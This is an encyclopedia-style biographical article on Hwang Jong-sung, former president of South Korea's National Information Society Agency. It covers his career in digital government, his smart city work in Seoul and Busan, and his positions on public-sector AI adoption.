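# Hwang Jong-sung: career, presidency of Korea's National Information Society Agency and views on government AI

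## The National Information Society Agency and Hwang's term as its president

Hwang Jong-sung (황종성) is a South Korean political scientist and a former president of the National Information Society Agency (NIA), the public agency that helps the country's ministries plan and build digital government and bring AI into public services. According to a World Bank profile, he joined the agency in 1995 and became its president in 2022. Kim Hyeong-cheol (김형철) succeeded him around 1 April 2026. English-language sources also use other spellings of Hwang's name, including Hwang Jong-seong and Hwang Jongseong, and his own slides use Jong-Sung Hwang.

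The president of the NIA speaks for an agency that works on many of the government's digital projects, while the ministries above it decide policy. That position has a long history, most of which predates the current interest in AI.

### From computerization to AI

The government set up the agency in 1987 as the National Computerization Agency (한국전산원). Its work is known in Korean policy as informatization, or bringing computers, networks and data into government and society. In *Korea's Data Ecosystem*, a talk for the World Bank, Hwang (2022) divided the history of this work into phases. From 1987 to 1995, the work was to computerize the state's basic records in five areas: public administration, finance, education, national defence and security. A board under the country's president, chaired by a minister, oversaw it. Over the next five years, Korea gained a nationwide broadband network,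 a framework law on informatization and a ministry for information and communications technology (ICT). From 2001 to 2007, the presidency pushed to join the separate online services into one e-government.

In 2008, the government broke up the ICT ministry and spread its duties over several bodies, which Hwang describes in his slide as a "weakening of ICT governance". Government 3.0, a programme to open public data and join up services, followed in the mid-2010s. From 2017, a presidential committee on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" took over the strategy. Throughout these 35 years, the agency worked for whichever committee or ministry was in charge.

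The agency used the English name National Computerization Agency until 2006, and the old name still appears in biographies and reference works. It took its present Korean name, 한국지능정보사회진흥원 (roughly "Korean agency for promoting the intelligent information society"), in December 2020. The name uses the vocabulary of a framework act on intelligent informatization, No. 17344, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) lists as promulgated on 9 June 2020. That act covers the government's comprehensive plans for such a society, the action plans under them, and the officials in charge of informatization. Article 10 of an older statute, the framework act on informatization promotion, had dealt with the agency. By Hwang's chronology, the first framework law dates from the second half of the 1990s, so the agency existed for some years before that law provided for it.

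### What the agency does and what it cannot do

NIA works mainly for two ministries. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety oversees digital government (the state's own systems and services), and the Ministry of Science and ICT oversees national technology and data policy. In Hwang's chart of how Korea governs its data, NIA gives both ministries "policy and technical support", while a separate institute does the same for local governments. The split between the ministries is old, and Hwang noted "two separate governances" for e-government and national ICT from 2001 to 2007 and again under Government 3.0. When the government created a National Data Policy Committee in 2022, it made both ministries executive secretaries, with the science ministry representing the private sector and the interior ministry representing the public sector.

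The OECD's *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government*, a chapter of its review of Korea, credits the country with "robust institutional arrangements" in this field. Hwang's chronology is less favourable, at least for the years after 2008, but the two assessments cover different periods. The agency answers to two authorities, so it probably has reason to care how well they work together.

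For example, in Hwang's first year NIA did much of the work of deciding what might go into a science ministry programme. The programme was meant to fit important national infrastructure with sensors, AI and "digital twins", which are computer models that track a physical object. UNIST's *2022년도 국가인프라 지능정보화 사업 추진과제 수요조사 실시 안내* (2022), a notice the university passed on to its researchers, names the ministry as the responsible department and NIA as the body making the announcement. From 7 to 21 November 2022, NIA asked researchers which projects they wanted, so that it could find and plan new ones.

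NIA also runs services that ordinary Koreans use. In a recruitment notice, the agency (한국지능정보사회진흥원, 2025) said it operates Government24, the state's online service portal, a digital assistant for citizens called Guppy, and the public Wi-Fi on city buses nationwide. Its headquarters are in Daegu, in the south-east of the country.

Ko Yoon-seok, NIA's vice president for global cooperation, said in the World Bank's *Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) is a trusted partner* (2025) that the agency had been setting up information access centres in partner countries since 2002 and had 61 of them in 46 countries. He listed four priorities for the agency: using AI on problems such as public safety and disaster response, improving public services, narrowing the digital divide, and working with partners at home and abroad.

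For most of Hwang's term, the largest part of NIA's domestic work came under Digital Platform Government, a plan that President Yoon Suk-yeol's government began in 2022 to connect state data and services on shared platforms and use AI to deliver them. In the World Economic Forum's *Korea's new innovation strategy*, the chair of the plan's presidential committee presented AI and the cloud as ways to overcome the limits of existing public operations. The committee also took the plan to the regions. Sejong City (2023) announced an agreement with the committee on 18 September of that year, along with a local council of universities, professional institutions and companies. NIA was responsible for making the projects work. Jang Kyungmi, who became a vice president of the agency in the autumn of 2024, promised in her inaugural address to set up "a collaborative system among stakeholders" for the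 plan's third year, Asia Economy reported. She had previously run the Daegu centre of the National Information Resources Service.

By the end of Hwang's term, the language had shifted to AX, Korean shorthand for AI transformation (rebuilding an organisation's work around AI). The AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, had also come into force in January 2026. Ko called Korea the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, to pass a comprehensive AI law. NIA became an "AI policy centre" under the act, a body that supports national AI policy.

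The agency's divisions and teams now have names that use the same vocabulary. 최 (2026), in *[인사] 한국지능정보사회진흥원(NIA)*, published a list of appointments from 7 September 2026 for the news site iNews24. It includes one division for AI government and another for its infrastructure, with a team for moving systems to the cloud. It also includes a team for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. The agency still has teams for older concerns. 남 (2026), in *[인사] 한국지능정보사회진흥원*, listed team heads for digital skills and digital inclusion for ZDNet Korea in July.

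NIA advises, plans projects, operates systems and writes guidance. These accounts of its work don't include licensing, inspecting or fining companies, and Hwang's chart shows the Personal Information Protection Commission and the National Intelligence Service as separate from NIA. The agency's known functions all suggest that it has no power to regulate or penalise, though this is an inference. Neither Hwang nor his successor has spoken in public as though he had such a power. When Hwang wanted public institutions to adopt AI faster, he offered them support and clearer guidelines.

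### The president's office

Kim's current term, which ends in March 2029, suggests that the president serves for three years. The best comparison for who chooses the president is the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a sister agency that also works for the science ministry. Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Appoints Heo Seong-wook* in February 2022 that the ministry had appointed the head of its own network policy office to lead NIPA, also for three years. NIA may well fill its top post in a similar way. But NIA also answers to the interior ministry, and the NIPA case does not show who recommends candidates for NIA or whether the interior ministry has a say.

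(The two agencies are easy to confuse in English. The headline of Asia Economy's *National IT Industry Promotion Agency Welcomes President Kim Hyungcheol* has NIPA's name in it, although the article beneath is about NIA.)

The president has an employer's ordinary powers within the agency. Under Hwang, NIA announced in August 2025 that it would hire 15 permanent staff. Twelve posts, in AI policy, general management, business planning and global cooperation, were open to all, and the agency reserved three for high-school graduates, veterans and people with disabilities (Asia Economy, *National Information Society Agency to Hire 15 New Full-Time Employees*, 2025). Under Kim, NIA has named new heads of divisions and teams at least twice.

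The president also has some freedom to choose what the agency pushes for. Kim discussed this two months after he started, in the *Electronic Times* interview *김형철 한국지능정보사회진흥원(NIA)원장 “AI 강국 아키텍트 넘어 결과 격차 없는 기본사회 구현해야”* (최, 2026). He had visited the science ministry, the interior ministry and the National Assembly, which he called the agency's "customers". He was telling his staff to find a clear role for NIA. Where nobody had assigned it one, he thought it should still do any necessary work that no one else could do. He also said he lost sleep worrying that the government would soon want results from its AI spending and that people would ask where NIA had been.

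Kim's worry illustrates the limits of the NIA president's power fairly well. Central ministries and local governments run the AI projects he was talking about, and he wanted NIA to be their "architect". A president can propose, organise, persuade and assign staff where he thinks they will be useful, but he needs a ministry for nearly everything else. Hwang faced the same limits. His agency worked on Digital Platform Government because Yoon's government had chosen that policy.

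### When Hwang took office and when he left

The exact day of Hwang's appointment is uncertain, but it falls between 28 April and 31 December 2022. On 28 April he gave his World Bank talk as a "lead researcher" at NIA. The World Bank profile that dates his presidency to 2022 comes from the programme of an event on 24 May 2023 for the tenth anniversary of the bank's Korea office. He sat on a panel there as president.

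Orbicom's directory entry *Hwang, Jong-Sung* (2022) is weak evidence for narrowing the appointment date. It has a version date of September 2022 and lists him as a research fellow, which would put the appointment in the last four months of that year. But the biography in the same entry calls him executive vice president of the "National Computerization Agency", a name that had been out of use for about 16 years, so the research fellow title may be outdated too.

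The end of Hwang's term is clearer. He was still president when the agency announced its hiring round in August 2025, and he gave the 2026 New Year's address. DigitalToday reported that he promised in the address to support AX across 331 public institutions. Kim, the 16th president, took over three months later. News outlets differ by a day on the date of the ceremony at the Daegu headquarters. Asia Economy dated it to 1 April and said Kim also took office "on the 1st", while DigitalToday placed it on a Tuesday, which would be 31 March. Both reported a three-year term running to March 2029, which fits either date.

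Hwang thus served for more than three years, whichever day in 2022 he began. If his term was the same length as Kim's, it ended between late April and the end of December 2025, and he stayed in the post for roughly three to eleven months afterward. He may have received a formal extension or stayed on while the government looked for a successor. The two reports on Kim's inauguration do not mention a dismissal or a resignation. Lee Jae-myung succeeded Yoon as the country's president in June 2025, and the new administration may have taken time to fill such posts, but this is a guess that the dates alone cannot confirm.

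Hwang's successor, Kim, came from outside the agency and had a different professional background. He had worked in information technology for 38 years. He had been a senior researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, vice president of a multimedia company, a national standards coordinator and a programme manager at a state body that plans and evaluates ICT research, and had then headed the Software Policy and Research Institute. Some of his aims were close to Hwang's. In his inaugural address, he said he wanted NIA to become the main think tank for a government-wide AI transformation and to help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Hwang had taken up the top-three target, a government goal, in his New Year's address.

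In May 2026, after the change, the greeting page on NIA's English website, *Message from the President*, still carried Hwang's name. The text is older than his presidency. It refers to the agency's "31 years of experience", which, counted from 1987, dates it to 2018, before Hwang became president. Someone very likely wrote the greeting for a predecessor and later changed only the signature, so the page is not a reliable source for Hwang's own opinions or for who runs the agency.

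## Education and career before the presidency

Hwang earned a bachelor's degree in political science and diplomacy, then a master's and a doctorate in political science, all at Yonsei University in Seoul. Neither his fullest CV, a 2019 speaker's profile from the Korean news weekly 시사IN, nor the shorter English profiles give his thesis topic or the year of his doctorate. According to Orbicom, he did research on electronic government and online democracy alongside his agency job, and was a director of the Korea Political Science Association. He was also an adjunct professor at Yonsei's graduate school of information from 2007 to 2015.

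### Planning at the agency

Hwang joined the agency in 1995 and headed its informatization planning group and its management planning office, though the CV gives no dates for either post. Orbicom credits him with a "leading role as a project manager" in two national master plans, Cyber Korea 21 and e-Korea Vision 2006. Under Cyber Korea 21, from 1999, the government aimed to build a fast national network and a knowledge-based economy on top of it. Under e-Korea Vision 2006, from 2002, it turned to getting citizens, industries and public offices to use the network. Hwang's later timeline of Korean policy shows a similar shift after 2001, when "ubiquitous computing" (computers and sensors built into everyday surroundings) became one of the aims.

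It is hard to tell how much of either plan was his work, since ministries made the decisions and Orbicom gives no further detail about his role. He was also executive secretary of the National Informatization Evaluation Committee, so he helped both write plans and judge how well the government carried them out.

The same Orbicom entry calls him "Executive Vice President", but this is doubtful. His Korean CV lists no vice presidency, although it is detailed enough to include a seat on a Busan committee on exchange with North Korea. Cha (2021), in *NIA's New Deputy Director Park Won-jae, Former Policy Headquarters Chief*, reported that Park became NIA's sixth vice president in October 2021, for two years. If the five before him served about as long, the first took office around 2011, well after the agency had dropped the English name that Orbicom uses. This isn't proof, because the numbering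 may have restarted at a reorganisation, but the most likely explanation is that someone gave one of his planning or management posts an English title that overstated its seniority.

### Chief information officer of Seoul

Hwang ran information technology for the Seoul city government from 2011 to 2013. The city had set up an e-government planning group in March 1999 and, according to Seoul Solution, brought in an outside expert as chief information officer to lead it and give it authority. Hwang later held that post. He may have been on leave or secondment from NIA, since his CV lists him there without a break from 1995 onward, but none of his profiles mentions either arrangement.

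His main project was Smart Seoul 2015, the city's informatization plan for 2011 to 2015. According to the profiles, he launched it. But the city published the plan in June 2011, and a document of that size takes months to prepare, so he may have inherited much of it.

In *Smart Seoul 2015*, Seoul Metropolitan Government reported that it had carried out 72.4% of its previous plan, u-Seoul. The city and its district offices were running 63 small and medium-sized computer rooms, and the city had encrypted only 40% of its important databases of personal information. It budgeted 850 billion won for the next five years and wanted Seoul to stay first in the world in information technology and become one of the five most competitive cities.

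Some of the targets were about surveillance. Seoul had 31,396 closed-circuit cameras in 2011, and the number was growing by 39% a year. The city wanted to link 10,000 of them by 2015, up from about 1,000, and to have staff watch every crime-prevention camera live. It expected the five major types of crime to fall by at least 10%, citing the nearby city of Anyang, where crime had fallen by 14.71% after the authorities merged their camera systems. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one city, where crime could have fallen for other reasons.

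Most of the early results come from *Smart Cities* (Hwang and Choe, 2013), a case study for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. By the end of 2011, 2,792 city employees had used new "smart work" centres closer to their homes. By March 2012 all of Seoul's subway trains had Wi-Fi, and in April the city opened a data site with 880 datasets. Some other services in the case study predate the plan. The mobile portal, which had about five million visitors a month, dates from 2007, and a safety service for locating children and people with dementia dates from 2008.

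The city had planned to have 10,430 free public Wi-Fi sites by 2015. Global Opportunity Explorer, a catalogue of sustainability projects, listed 972 hotspots that year, including those in the subway. The two figures may measure different things, but the gap is more than tenfold, so the city probably fell far short of its target.

Progress on open data is harder to judge because the city changed which databases it counted. In the 2011 plan, it meant to open about 150 of its roughly 400 databases by 2015, which it gave as 35%. In the 2013 case study, the deadline for the 150 was a year earlier, in 2014, and they made up 100% because the total now included only databases that the city expected to release. The new percentage made the job look much more complete than it would have under the old definition.

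Several profiles of Hwang say that the ITU recommended Seoul as a model smart city. That claim seems to rest on a case study that Hwang wrote with an ITU official while he was Seoul's "Assistant Mayor for IT". It carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the ITU's. About two years later, Hwang cited it in a magazine article as a sign of Seoul's standing and listed the ITU as its author. The case study is useful for understanding what Seoul was building and why, but it isn't an independent assessment of his work.

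The paper is also the clearest statement of his views at the time. Hwang and Choe criticised u-Seoul for adding technology to existing infrastructure, which they said had improved transport and safety services but had not significantly improved residents' quality of life. They described a smart city as a "system of systems" that needs common standards, since without them every new connection costs more. They expected smart cities to start by improving single services, such as bus timetables, then join up everything within a sector, such as transport, and finally remove the boundaries between sectors. They wrote that most smart city projects in 2012 were still improving single services.

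Seoul became known for a data project that started around the time Hwang left. From 2013 the city used mobile phone records to work out where people travelled after midnight, and planned its night bus routes to match. *Building Smarter City through Big Data* (2015) reports that nine routes could serve over 42% of citizens with less than 1% of the number of buses that run in the daytime. How much Hwang contributed to the project is unclear. Smart Seoul 2015 ended on schedule, and in 2015 the Seoul Metropolitan Government had a contractor draw up its successor, *서울디지털기본계획 2020*.

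Hwang was also secretary-general of WeGO, the World e-Governments Organization of Cities and Local Governments, in the same years. Seoul chaired the organisation, which began in September 2010 with 50 cities. According to the ITU case study, its aims were to share knowledge of e-government, help cities in developing countries with technology, and make administration more efficient and open. Under the city's own plan, officials wanted a permanent secretariat and at least 100 member cities by 2015, and also intended to use the network to help Korean companies sell e-government systems abroad.

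### Government 3.0 and the trouble with new smart cities

Back at NIA, Hwang led the agency's big data centre until August 2014 and then its centre supporting the Government 3.0 programme, according to the Hong Kong Computer Society. From 2014 to 2017 he also sat on the Government 3.0 Committee, which designed and coordinated the government's reforms at vice-ministerial level. The government awarded him the Order of Civil Merit, Camellia Medal, in 2016, though his profiles don't include the reason.

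The Government 3.0 name fell out of use after a change of government in 2017, but some of the program's institutions continued. In his 2022 talk on Korea's data, Hwang listed the Open Data Strategy Committee, created in 2013, as still active. One of its main tasks was to settle disputes over releasing data, either between agencies or between the government and private parties.

While he headed the Government 3.0 centre, Hwang wrote about smart cities as an export business in *해외진출의 신시장, 스마트 도시* ("Smart cities, a new market for going abroad"), an article for the magazine *World & Cities*. He was enthusiastic about the market but fairly critical of Korea's record. He wrote that foreigners knew only the "u-City" projects that Korea had pursued since about 2005, such as the new towns of Songdo and Dongtan, and that some of those had stalled. He thought older cities like Seoul and Busan had often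 achieved more.

His main explanation was about money. In Songdo, the developer paid for the smart systems and recovered the cost by selling property. Hwang understood why this attracts investment while the property market is strong, but a developer leaves once it has sold the homes, so it has little reason to care how the systems run or what residents want from them. He also objected to the alternatives. A company that operates a service will stay, but it may raise fares or turn a public service into a business. Having the local government pay for everything causes the fewest side problems, but most local governments can't afford it. If the central government pays, cities without a project can fairly complain. He concluded that nobody had yet found an investment model that worked.

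He also warned developing countries that foreign suppliers offer inducements to tie a city to their own technology. He advised them to buy foreign systems if necessary, but first to learn enough to choose standards and evaluate what the suppliers were selling. He admitted that Korea could design only some parts of a smart city and relied on multinational companies in fields such as energy. He favoured trying out new services in "living labs", where residents test them in ordinary city life.

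### The Busan pilot city

Hwang was master planner of a national pilot smart city in Busan from 2018 to July 2021, while remaining a lead researcher at NIA. The site was empty land inside Eco Delta City, a large development where three rivers meet. About three years before taking the role, he had criticised the way new towns like this one were financed.

The government chose the site in January 2018, and the planners had a basic concept by July and an implementation plan by December. The July document, Smart City Korea's *부산EDC 스마트시티 기본구상(안)* (2018), has three themes: new industries, water technology and digital services. It also includes living labs, which Hwang had recommended in his article, and a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

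Hwang explained his thinking on smart cities in SPRi's *스마트시티 미래와 발전전략* ("The future of smart cities and a strategy for developing them"), slides from about 2018. He began with what he called the winter of the smart city. Developers had started work on as many as 13 u-City new towns in a single year in the 2000s, but on only one between 2010 and 2016. He compared this to the "AI winter", the long slump in AI research that ended when computers began to learn from large amounts of data. He expected smart cities to recover in the same way.

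He then gave a reason for rebuilding cities, borrowed from the physicist Geoffrey West. As a city's population grows, its output, wages and patents grow faster than the population, while it needs fewer roads and petrol stations per person. But crime also grows faster than the population, and Hwang added wasted resources, long commutes and a loss of personal freedom, which he called the "curse of scale". He wanted technology to reduce these problems while keeping the economic benefits.

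His answer was to treat the city as a platform. A city built as a product, in his terms, performs the functions its planners chose at the start. On a platform, citizens and companies can keep adding services of their own, because the expensive shared parts are already there and each new idea costs less to try. For Busan he proposed three sets of shared parts:

- The "digital city" would have common computing power, 5G networks, security monitoring and a data hub.
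- The "augmented city" would have a live three-dimensional model of the district and precise positioning indoors and out, so that information could reach people at the place where they needed it.
- The "robot city" would have streets without kerbs for wheeled machines, homes and furniture designed with robots in mind, and a control centre for them.

Hwang wanted a "self-organising" city, in which people and devices could restore order without a central control tower. Yet his proposal included control centres for both the robots and the city, and security monitoring of the whole district. He may have seen these as a first stage, but he doesn't explain in the slides how the city would then become self-organising.

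He gave the pilot's area as 2.2 square kilometres, with 8,500 of Eco Delta City's 75,100 residents, and expected people to start living there in 2021. The first part built was the Smart Village, a residential complex also meant to be a living lab. In October 2021, 박 reported in *수공, 부산 에코델타 스마트시티 조성 현장점검 등 간담회 성료* that the builders were installing about 40 new technologies and that residents were due by the end of the year. The Centre for Liveable Cities' *Busan Eco Delta City* gives the site's area as 2.8 square kilometres and also mentions an Urban Tech House and a Smart Park there.

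The main development took longer. According to the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport's *Submitting letters of intent to participate in two consortiums* (2020), two groups of companies were competing for it, and the project's managers planned to pick a preferred bidder that November. The technology company LG CNS did not become the preferred bidder until 18 May 2022, ten months after Hwang had left the role. LG (2022) put the cost at about 5.4 trillion won, over five years of construction and ten of operation. The long operating period partly answers Hwang's old objection, since the builder can't sell the development and leave once it is built. It is unclear whether he had argued for this.

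Critics have since found the result disappointing. Kim (2025), in *Smart City, Real Estate Engine*, argued for the local news site Breeze in Busan that the project put land sales ahead of data systems. Hwang had written something similar about Songdo. The city later held the first public demonstration, which consisted of four robots in two apartment complexes: a drinks dispenser, a patrol robot, a cleaner and a small delivery robot. The organisers presented them as "core smart-life services". Breeze in Busan's *Eco Delta’s Launch Shows a National Smart-City Vision Reduced to Apartment Gadgets* contrasted them with the integrated systems promised to the public.

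Breeze in Busan's *Why Eco Delta City Doesn’t Feel Like a City—Yet* describes residents of the wider development who depend on cars and often commute for more than an hour. City officials welcomed a plan for two new bus routes as a timely solution, but the article calls it largely symbolic. Hwang had wanted to reduce the burdens of city life, including long commutes.

Hwang is not known to have replied publicly to these articles. In partial defence of the project, a bidder was chosen in 2022 and construction was to take five years, so nobody could have expected a finished district in 2025. It is also unclear how much he could be blamed, since the land ministry and K-water, the state water company, commissioned the development, and he had left before the first residents were due. Still, robots in apartment buildings are very different from his proposal, which gave more importance to the underlying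 shared systems than to any one machine.

### The 2022 talk on data

By April 2022, when he spoke to the World Bank about Korea's data, Hwang was applying the platform idea to the whole country. He described three ways to organise digital services. In an "ICT-driven" system, each service has its own devices and infrastructure. In a "data-driven" one, the services remain separate but share data. In a "platform-driven" one, they run on common platforms, or on separate platforms that work together, so a new service doesn't need its own infrastructure.

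He thought Korea should move towards platforms and proposed a "national data infrastructure" to do this. It would include a data space connecting platforms across the country, which he compared to Gaia-X, a European project for linking cloud and data services. It would also include 5G, digital twins, facilities for robots, and a network of large test sites. Most of these had been in his plans for Busan. In the slides, he gave no costs and didn't say who would run the system, which matters because he said responsibility for data in Korea was split between two ministries.

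Hwang also said in the talk that Korea had followed "decades-long consistent" data strategies under every government since 1987. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline in his slides, in which one government broke up the ICT ministry and others kept replacing the committees in charge. Both can be true if he meant the strategies' aims, which did build on one another. The state first created databases, then shared them, analysed them, and tried to earn money from them. He cited the growth of the data industry from 16.85 trillion won in 2019 to 19.27 trillion in 2020 as a sign of progress.

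Within months, the new Yoon government made shared platforms the centre of its digital policy. Hwang's talk shows that he held similar views before he became NIA's president, but it is not evidence that he helped shape the government's plan.

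## What he argued for as president, and the objections

Hwang kept the platform idea when he became president, but he talked mostly about AI. He outlined his programme at a press conference in Seoul on 24 April 2024. "Our top priority is AI response," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIA Director Hwang Jong-seong*. Under the name "NIA 4.0", the agency would work on AI rules and policies, build AI infrastructure, and create early demand for AI services. He wanted Korea to become the strongest country in the world at using AI.

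NIA planned to spend 25% of its 686.9 billion won budget on AI projects in 2024 and to raise that share to more than 50% by 2027. The 2024 AI budget included 112.4 billion won for national AI infrastructure, 52.7 billion for promoting the use of AI, and 5.37 billion for supporting national AI policy. The 2027 target falls in Kim's term and may be fairly easy to meet on paper, because NIA had built databases and networks for decades and could count some of that work as AI projects.

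### AI in public services

In March 2024, Hwang argued for AI in public services at the World Bank's first Global Digital Summit in Washington. According to the World Bank, he described a strategy based on AI models, data and cloud computing. These depend on one another. A model that answers questions about Korean benefits needs Korean data, and an agency that can share computing power can try AI without first buying its own.

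NIA and the science ministry developed AI Hub, a website with training data in 14 categories, including Korean language, healthcare, law and disasters, according to the OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*.

Hwang's main example was "My AI Assistant", an application that notifies people about government services and answers their questions. People miss out on benefits because they don't know they qualify, and a government that already holds the relevant records could tell them. He also said officials should design services from the citizen's point of view, guided by the Digital Bill of Rights, the government's statement of people's rights online.

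The World Bank puts the service's reach at "millions of Koreans" but gives no exact number of users and no error rate. "Millions" could mean people who had signed up, had received a message, or were able to use the service. The service may be Guppy, the digital assistant that NIA operates, but this is only a guess based on the similar descriptions.

The next step was for AI to carry out requests as well as answer questions. On 10 March 2026, in Hwang's last weeks as president, Kakao (2026) announced a pilot of an "AI National Secretary" with the interior ministry. People could use it in the messaging app KakaoTalk to get digital certificates and reserve public facilities. NIA and the ministry also ran a contest for ideas on how AI could handle a citizen's request from start to finish. The contest notice, *AI 기반 민원 서비스 혁신 시나리오 및 개발 방법 공모전 안내* (NIA, 2026), listed 11 prizes worth 5.3 million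 won in total and a deadline of 6 March. The government was evidently still looking for basic ideas two years after the summit.

Kim, the agency's head, told ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that people should be able to reach all the government services they need through a single AI, instead of going from one site to another (장, 2026, *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결…'OO24' 찾아다니는 시대 끝낼 것"*). The interview suggests that the agency kept Hwang's aim of joined-up services after he left, but that he had not achieved it.

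The best independent evidence is favourable, though it mostly concerns preparation. On the OECD's 2023 index, Korea scored 0.89 out of 1 for AI maturity in government, the highest of 33 countries and well above the average of 0.53. The index covers measures such as strategies, oversight bodies and transparency rules, as well as actual use. By late 2023, Hwang had been president for little more than a year at most, so his predecessors probably deserve much of the credit. In a separate OECD survey of 13 Korean public institutions, eight used AI in internal work and eight used it for services and policymaking. None used it for financial management, procurement or preventing fraud.

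### Foreseeing social problems

Hwang also spoke at a seminar on solving social problems with AI, held at NIA's Seoul office. He argued that these problems now appear and change so quickly that the government should use AI to predict and prepare for them. He promised to strengthen NIA's own ability to do this, Asia Business Daily reported. One session was about whether jobs were safe in the AI era and another about whether generative AI could work in public services, so the organisers treated AI as a possible source of social problems as well as a way to predict them.

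A flood warning system may show roughly what he had in mind, though NIA did not run it. According to the OECD, the environment and science ministries use AI to analyse readings from more than 670 stations and predict river levels. They expanded the system from 75 monitoring points to 223, and navigation apps now warn drivers near a flood risk.

But rivers are an easier case than most social problems. Officials can soon check a flood forecast against a river gauge. If they predict unemployment or isolation in a district and act on the prediction, they may change the outcome, which makes the prediction harder to check. Predicting social problems also requires data about people, and a false alarm about a person can do more harm than one about a river. There is no known example of NIA, under Hwang, predicting a social problem and helping the government prevent it.

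### AI in public institutions

Hwang went further in his 2026 New Year's address. According to DigitalToday, he said that AX in public institutions would be the "decisive battleground" of the AI era, and that AX at 331 of them would become the foundation of national AI competitiveness. These institutions are state-owned companies, funds and agencies, including NIA itself, rather than ministries or city governments.

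Hwang's 2024 plan to create early demand helps explain why he thought public institutions mattered so much. A railway or a health insurer can give a young AI company steady income and a difficult real-world test. Governments are also large customers, with public procurement averaging 13% of GDP across OECD countries. Public institutions that buy useful systems can improve their own services and help Korean companies grow.

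It is less clear that they would be decisive. Korea could have heavy public use of AI and still have companies that can't sell it abroad. Institutions might also adopt AI mainly to meet a target, since the previous government's 2024 strategy aimed for 95% public-sector adoption by 2030. Hwang seems to have seen this problem. He said NIA would help institutions choose projects tied to their own goals, though he also wanted results quickly.

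NIA set up a support centre for this work in August 2025. MLex's *South Korea creates support center to spur public-sector AI adoption* (2025) reported that the agency was responding to fast-growing demand from public institutions and to the government's policy direction. NIA also held a workshop with the finance ministry for these institutions. It is unclear how many of the 331 institutions the centre had helped by the time Hwang left, or whether their services improved.

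A separate, similarly named centre for public AI projects opened in April 2026, eight months after Hwang's. According to 최 (2026), in *[2026 공공AI 박람회] 〈중〉 AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로*, it supports the new government's plan for 30 core projects and 12 smaller ones meant to get AI adoption started.

### Sharing the benefits

In the address, Hwang also called for an "AI basic society" in which every citizen benefits from AI. He said NIA would teach people to understand and use AI, with education and support designed for vulnerable groups. He also promised to share Korea's experience with developing countries.

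Most of this vocabulary came from the government. Public AX, the AI basic society and a global AI initiative are all headings in the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, whose three main policy areas date from September 2025. But NIA was already concerned about access. Asia Business Daily's *Jang Kyungmi Appointed as Vice President of Korea Intelligent Information Institute* reported that in October 2024, under the previous government, NIA's new vice president promised policies that would let all citizens enjoy digital technology as a basic right. Hwang probably believed in the goal, even if he took its name from the government.

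His most specific proposal was for other countries. At the 2024 summit he announced a programme with the World Bank to narrow the "AI divide" by providing training data, computing power and courses for experts. A country with good internet access may still lack data in its own languages or the computers to train a model. The announcement did not include a budget or a list of countries. NIA has since worked with Nigeria and Bhutan on practical digital skills. Its vice president, Ko, described this work to the World Bank in 2025 as a response to growing interest in AI and data, but did not present it as part of Hwang's programme.

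At his press conference, Hwang said that Korea had its own alternative model, independent of the leading countries, and that he wanted to support "Korean-style AI capabilities" in developing countries. Korea also had some national interest in this, since a country that learns on Korean systems may later buy them. In his 2015 article on smart cities, Hwang had warned developing countries about foreign suppliers who tie customers to their technology, and the same caution would apply to Korean suppliers.

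In a June 2026 interview with the *Electronic Times*, written up by 최, Kim spoke of an "outcome gap", in which people may all have AI but get very different results from it. A draft decree of May 2026 expanded the groups vulnerable to exclusion from AI to include job seekers, farmers, fishers, women returning to work and employees of small companies outside the capital region, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The law guarantees these groups a part in making policy.

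### Trust and AI risk

In April 2024 Hwang called on the National Assembly to pass the AI Basic Act urgently. He expected "dozens or hundreds" of related laws to follow, and thought parliament should agree on the general framework first, then deal with the others one by one.

During his term, NIA also published an ethics guidebook on generative AI with the Korea Communications Commission in 2023, covering copyright, misinformation and users' rights. The next year, NIA and the interior ministry trained public officials to introduce and use AI services. The OECD lists both among Korea's efforts to use AI responsibly.

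Hwang's known statements on risk concern safety and security standards, responsibility for mistakes, and unequal access. He is not known to have commented on catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems. The closest source is a 2025 World Bank newsletter, which opens with predictions of artificial general intelligence by the end of the decade and describes NIA as "ahead of the trend". In the newsletter's interview, Ko spoke about ethics, data protection and safety in general terms. Hwang may have had private views on catastrophic risk, and another state body, the AI Safety Institute, was responsible for studying it.

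### Whether rules hold back useful public AI

Hwang's most disputable position, in the New Year's address, was a promise to refine safety and security standards so that "rules and responsibility" would not block AX in the public sector. Some rules may forbid useful projects or fit only older technology. Officials may also avoid projects that no rule forbids, because they fear blame if the system makes a mistake. Clear standards would help officials defend their decisions if they had followed them.

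But "refining" a standard could mean making it clearer or weaker, and it is unclear from DigitalToday's report which he meant. The difference matters to citizens because they can't apply to another government for a pension, whereas they can switch shops if a shopping assistant gives them bad advice.

The view that existing rules fit AI badly has good support. In *AI 사업의 본질에 맞는 새로운 사업 관리 패러다임* (김), a visiting professor at the Korean science university KAIST argues that public bodies still manage AI projects like older IT projects, in which a contractor builds to a fixed design. AI projects have uncertain results, depend heavily on data and need constant experiments. A National Assembly debate on 10 August 2026 focused on how to change the way the government orders and contracts for AI, according to 남 (2026), in *[현장] 공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*.

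But these arguments are mainly about buying and managing AI, whereas Hwang promised to work on safety and security standards. A ministry could let contractors experiment more without relaxing any safety requirement.

The OECD gives critics of faster adoption a stronger case. It describes several of Korea's policies on safe public-sector AI as non-binding and says the country has no complete, up-to-date public list of government AI projects. Agencies may record their uses on AI Hub but don't have to. The United States requires its agencies to update their inventories at least once a year, and Britain, Chile, France and the Netherlands also have public registers. Without a complete list, outsiders can't easily tell which systems the Korean government uses, let alone how often they fail.

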